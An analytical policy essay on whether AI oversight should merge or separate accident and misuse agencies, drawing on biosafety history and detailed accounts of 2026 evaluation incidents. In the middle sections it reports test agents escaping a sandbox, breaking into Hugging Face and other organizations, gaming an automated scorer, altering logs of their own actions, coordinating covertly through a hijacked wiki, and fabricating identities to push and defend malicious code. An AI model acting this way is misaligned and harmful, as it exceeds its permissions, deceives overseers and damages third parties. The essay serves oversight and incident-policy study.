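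Opponents of a new agency can cite a warning from two of its supporters. In 2022, Gillum and one of the two co-authors of the 2024 proposal for a merged agency were among the writers who warned in Issues in Science and Technology that mingling biosafety with biosecurity could weaken both. They explained that biosafety grew out of microbiology and worker protection, while biosecurity has more in common with law enforcement and its habits of secrecy. They wanted practitioners to test any combination before governments relied on it. Nobody seems to have run such a test before the 2024 proposal appeared.

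In *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, several specialists replied to Gillum's later article. A former FBI agent wrote that the earliest warnings had come from scientists who noticed something odd, never from lists or fixed rules. A fellow at the American Enterprise Institute feared that partisan fights would change the rules with every president. An official at the National Academies recalled that the government had set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which reviewed the H5N1 papers, to do much of what Gillum wanted. But that board can only advise. The Federation of American Scientists says in *Transforming American Biosecurity* that when the White House spots a new danger, no single agency has authority to deal with it across the government.

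The proposed agency might also repeat the problem that Carrigan measured, because besides regulating, it would fund safety research, train workers and help the biotechnology industry grow. An agency that earns praise for helping companies may hesitate to shut one down. NTI wants its version to be an "innovation hub".

Moving the staff would take time too. Britain took about seven years to transfer inspection and then licensing of animal pathogens from one existing body to another, and the American plan would draw on at least five agencies. Experienced inspectors might leave during the move, and those who stayed would lose easy access to scientists at CDC and USDA.

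A smaller reform could fix the clearest conflict of interest. Swiss officials found that one of their inspectorates belonged to the same hierarchy as a laboratory it inspected, so they permanently assigned inspectors from another jurisdiction to that laboratory. Congress could likewise send outside inspectors to the laboratories that CDC and USDA own, and leave the other registered laboratories under the existing program.

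## Does the division hold when the AI system itself does the harm? The 2026 testing incidents

Laboratory regulators can assume that pathogens do not make plans. A virus escapes when a filter fails or a person carries it out, whereas an AI agent can search for a way out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked real organizations or people, although nobody had told them to.

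The comparison with biology is weakest when the AI system itself does the harm. A deliberate release of a pathogen always involves a person with a plan, so biosafety staff can concentrate on leaks and biosecurity staff on people. But an AI agent can use stolen passwords and false identities to carry out a whole intrusion that no person intended. Such an intrusion is an accident, even though it looks like an attack to the victim.

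### Three disclosures in two weeks

The three disclosures, on July 21, July 30 and August 4, all concerned tests of hacking skill. The testers wanted to measure the models' full ability, so they ran them without the filters that normally stop customers from using the models to hack.

OpenAI meant its test environment to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got out on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, taking control of some systems and copying four private collections of code. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarizes the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the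 attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers to the test without solving it properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they altered records of their own actions.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests. The oldest of the three models realized that its target was real and kept attacking. Another briefly suspected that it was on the real internet, convinced itself otherwise,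 and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

The British institute ran one test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so none had escaped. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

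### Who noticed, and who heard about it

| Tester | Who noticed | When those affected heard from the tester | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI a week after the break-in | July 20 | METR and Redwood Research, covering July 7 to 13 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, up to three months later | July 27 for two organizations; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on July 30 | Under discussion with METR in July |
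| AISI | A student, and AISI's own security team | By August 4 for GitHub, which hosted the project | Planned with METR |

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside its research network, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, told the supplier about the flaw, and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the agents had been messaging one another, or why it mattered, and a day later agents were on the public internet.

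Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. Its staff could tell that an AI system had carried it out, but not whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 OpenAI received another alert about its agents, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords and had the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, so each company had been holding part of the evidence.

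Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. OpenAI's public account of one accident thus led to the discovery of three more, as supporters of open accident reporting would expect.

In the British case, a Texas student named Sinan Can Demir warned the software project's maintainer about the malicious code. The agent then used a fake account to try to discredit Demir, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent looked like a criminal to Demir and the maintainer, but AISI could read the agent's transcript and knew within hours that its own test had gone wrong.

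### Police, prosecutors and a consumer agency

Hugging Face reported its intruder to law enforcement before publishing anything about the breach. By the time OpenAI realized its agents were responsible, someone had already alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters account in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had come forward, but OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. The FBI does not appear to have published any findings.

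No safety regulator had a clear right to a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Because nobody was hurt and little damage was done, the Hugging Face case could count only as deception of a developer, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that it met every part of that definition. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes more firmly that California did not require a report.

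In July, the public could not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood answered that question on August 26, when they described the altered records. If California's 15-day deadline had started on July 20, it would have passed three weeks before that. When a duty to report depends on whether there was deception, an investigation may have to finish before anyone knows that a report was due.

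Officials relied on existing laws. On August 4, the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa, wrote to OpenAI. They told the company to preserve its records and suggested that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws (State attorneys general, 2026). According to the Iowa Attorney General, they also demanded that OpenAI halt such tests until it could show that it controlled them. Alabama issued a subpoena on August 24.

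The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive conduct during the summer and confirmed it on September 30. Washenko (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the agency had subpoenaed both companies by mid-October. These officials can punish a company or make it change its practices, but it is not their job to explain to other developers why the agents behaved as they did.

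METR and Redwood came closest to doing that job, but OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13, which left out the June 27 decision to let the test run and the July 5 repair. An independent investigator with subpoena power could have chosen its own dates. The FTC also planned to ask METR for information, according to a CBS report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). If companies expect whatever they show METR to reach an enforcement agency, they may show it less.

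OpenAI made some changes without being ordered to. It said in August that it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research systems, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Gizmodo reported that the company also called on California to strengthen the state's AI safety law.

A separate case tested Europe's combined rulebook. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts over two months, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found the posts. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the takeover on September 5, after keeping quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI called the episode misalignment and filed an incident report with the European Commission. The Commission would not say when it received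 the report.

TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out two gaps in the EU's reporting rules. The EU's code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but not strange behavior that does no measurable damage. The duties also begin only when a developer puts a model on the market, and an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face incident. An office that covers both accidents and misuse can still miss an incident if the threshold for reporting is too high.

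### The same break-in under two systems

Suppose the United States had had two AI agencies in July, one for accidents and one for misuse. Suppose also that developers had to report any agent that took control of a system without permission, even if nobody was hurt. The case might have gone like this:

1. On July 6 OpenAI tells the accident agency that agents have taken over an internal service. The agency accepts the repair.
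2. On July 16 Hugging Face reports a break-in to the misuse agency, which starts looking for a criminal or a foreign government. It has never seen OpenAI's report.
3. On July 20 the two companies compare notes and identify OpenAI's agents. The misuse agency passes its file to the accident agency. This is the first handover.
4. In August the accident agency asks whether anyone at OpenAI behaved recklessly. If it thinks so, it sends the evidence to prosecutors, which is the second handover. They would face an unsettled question that Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, raise: whether the federal hacking law can reach a company whose agent broke in on its own.
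5. The accident agency wants to publish what it has learned. Because criminals could copy some of the agents' methods, it first sends its draft to the misuse agency. This is the third handover.

In a merged agency, both companies' reports would go to the same office. If both companies had named the OpenAI server, a simple search could have connected the reports on July 16, four days sooner. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, where the break-in had ended on July 13, but it might have helped OpenAI, where agents gained further control of internal systems on July 19. The third handover would take place between colleagues, but the second would remain because prosecutors would still work outside the agency.

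The merged agency therefore avoids two of the three handovers, but the four days come from searching both files together. Two agencies could do that with a shared database if they entered details promptly and had permission to exchange them. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials may share about companies' internal use of AI. OpenAI's lawyers might also write a less detailed report on July 6 if they knew the misuse agency could read it.

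Neither arrangement would have led an overseer to step in when it would have helped most. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI's staff saw agents behaving suspiciously and let the test continue. To stop the test then, an overseer would have needed a rule requiring OpenAI to report such warnings immediately, staff who understood them, and the power to halt a test, all of which matter more here than the boundary between agencies.

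During the cleanup, a safeguard against misuse also got in the way of people responding to an accident. Hugging Face's staff first asked leading commercial models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers. A misuse agency that set rules for such filters would have little reason to consider this problem, whereas a merged agency would hear about it from its own accident staff.

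### Other differences between AI and pathogens

An agent's ability to plan changes what accident specialists need to know. Suppose a test environment has one flaw, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. With a single agent, the environment is fairly safe. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is about 70 percent. If the agents can exchange messages, the discovery soon spreads to the rest, which can't happen among microbes in separate tubes. Anyone who wants to contain agents therefore has to assume, as a security engineer does, that something will look for the weakest point. That weakens the case for separate experts and favors a single institution, or at least a shared staff.

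A thief can grow a biological culture from a stolen drop, but a stolen model can also cross the world over a network and work exactly like the original. When Hugging Face first described its intruder, it could not say whether the agents ran on a company's hosted model or on one whose weights anyone can download. A company that hosts a model may have records and can switch it off, but perhaps nobody can switch off a model once other people have its weights. Before weights get out, shared precautions such as the data limit described earlier favor one institution. Afterward, an accident agency has no developer in control to inspect, and finding the people who run the copies is work for police and intelligence services, which favors a separate misuse agency.

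A single capability test can provide evidence about both accident risk and malicious-actor risk. AISI was measuring skills that a criminal might exploit when it saw "risks around autonomy and deception" more clearly than ever before. This favors having one body do the testing. But a test without the usual safeguards doesn't show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

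The tests also created the danger. To learn what a malicious person could do with a model, the testers removed its filters, and AISI also gave it internet access. Those choices made the tests a better measure of misuse risk but made an accident more likely. Biodefense research has the same problem, since laboratories that study likely weapons can accidentally release them. An agency responsible for both risks would have to consider whether a more realistic test was worth the extra danger.

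Hundreds of laboratories hold dangerous pathogens, but only a few companies have the most capable AI models. Arnold and Llerena expect these companies' internal models to be more capable than their public ones and think the gap may grow. With so few sites, a regulator could keep staff permanently at each developer, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Cost favors a single institution, because two agencies would send two teams to the same buildings and recruit from the same small group of specialists. All three testers, for example, had turned to METR or planned to.

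The small number of companies also strengthens the case for an investigator independent of the regulator, because a regulator that deals with the same three or four firms every day may come to depend on them. An outside investigator could also compare cases across firms. On August 4 OpenAI disclosed that its models, too, had broken into a real website during a test with Irregular, in circumstances much like one of Anthropic's incidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* quotes a source who said incomplete agreement about testing procedures was to blame. An investigator who had seen the first case could have asked Irregular's other clients to check their tests.

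### Were these ordinary accidents?

Some people think the incidents need no new theory. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, an expert named Cools says that switching off specific safeguards is "a human decision" and that the system followed its instructions. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. On this view, a company told software to hack and left a connection open by mistake, and the software hacked as instructed. The mistake resembles that of the CDC laboratory that sent out anthrax it wrongly believed to be dead. An accident regulator would already know to make testers check every connection, watch the test while it runs, and get approval before they remove a safeguard.

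This account fits Anthropic's incidents well, although its oldest model carried on after identifying the target as real. It fits the British case less well. In some runs a faulty prompt made the puzzle appear to have no permitted solution, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed. It fits OpenAI's case worst, because the agents got past controls OpenAI had built to contain them and then altered the evidence. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told WNYC that, as far as anyone could tell, the AI did the hack "all by itself".

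Even so, accident risk has always included systems that pursue the wrong goal, so the existing categories can cover all of these cases once investigators know the facts. Intent still matters at that point, because sanctions could be a sensible response to a deliberate attack but not to a badly run test. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had done the same things to Hugging Face on purpose. He said people would probably call it cyber-espionage, and that indictments or sanctions would eventually follow.

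The categories are much less useful on the first day of an incident, in biology too. In 1984, 751 people in an Oregon town caught salmonella, and health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. About a year later, investigators learned that members of a religious group had deliberately contaminated the salad bars. At Hugging Face, an accident was mistaken for an attack, which is a newer kind of error. Health officials are used to asking whether anyone intended an outbreak, because outbreaks often have innocent causes, but until this year a break-in with stolen passwords was nearly always proof of intent.

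### What would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of AI incidents whose cause is unclear when they are first reported, but nobody appears to have published it. Suppose overseers receive 200 reports a year, and that two separate agencies send half of the unclear cases to the wrong place and lose four days each time. If 5 percent of cases are unclear, separation adds 20 days of delay a year, which better reporting by developers could easily make up for. If 60 percent are unclear, it adds 240 days, and agents may still be active on each of them.

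The 2026 incidents suggest that the share of cases that begin with an unknown cause depends on who notices first. Anthropic and AISI could read their agents' transcripts, and within about a day each knew roughly what had happened. Hugging Face could see only an intruder, and it needed four days and contact from OpenAI to learn what had happened. If developers get better at monitoring their own agents, fewer cases will begin with an unknown cause, and the case for merging agencies will weaken. That case will grow stronger if more capable models spread as downloadable weights, because victims will more often be the first to notice.

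To measure this, a registry would have to record who made the first report, what cause they suspected, what investigators finally concluded, and every agency that held the file in between. The people using it would also have to apply its categories consistently. The OECD's automated incident monitor attributed the wiki takeover to "malfunction and misuse" (*OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, 2026), although nobody had told the agents to target the site. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and which records developers should keep for investigators. After the Hugging Face incident, developers should also keep those records where the agents can't edit them.

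Voluntary reports would give a misleading share. When KQED looked in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic among frontier developers had publicly disclosed agents getting loose, and the others could have had good containment or poor monitoring. Auditors could instead search every developer's test records for the same behavior. This would be a large task, but it is possible. By September Anthropic had scanned 481 million of its own transcripts, according to TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, and it traced the cases it found to tests built by a single contractor.
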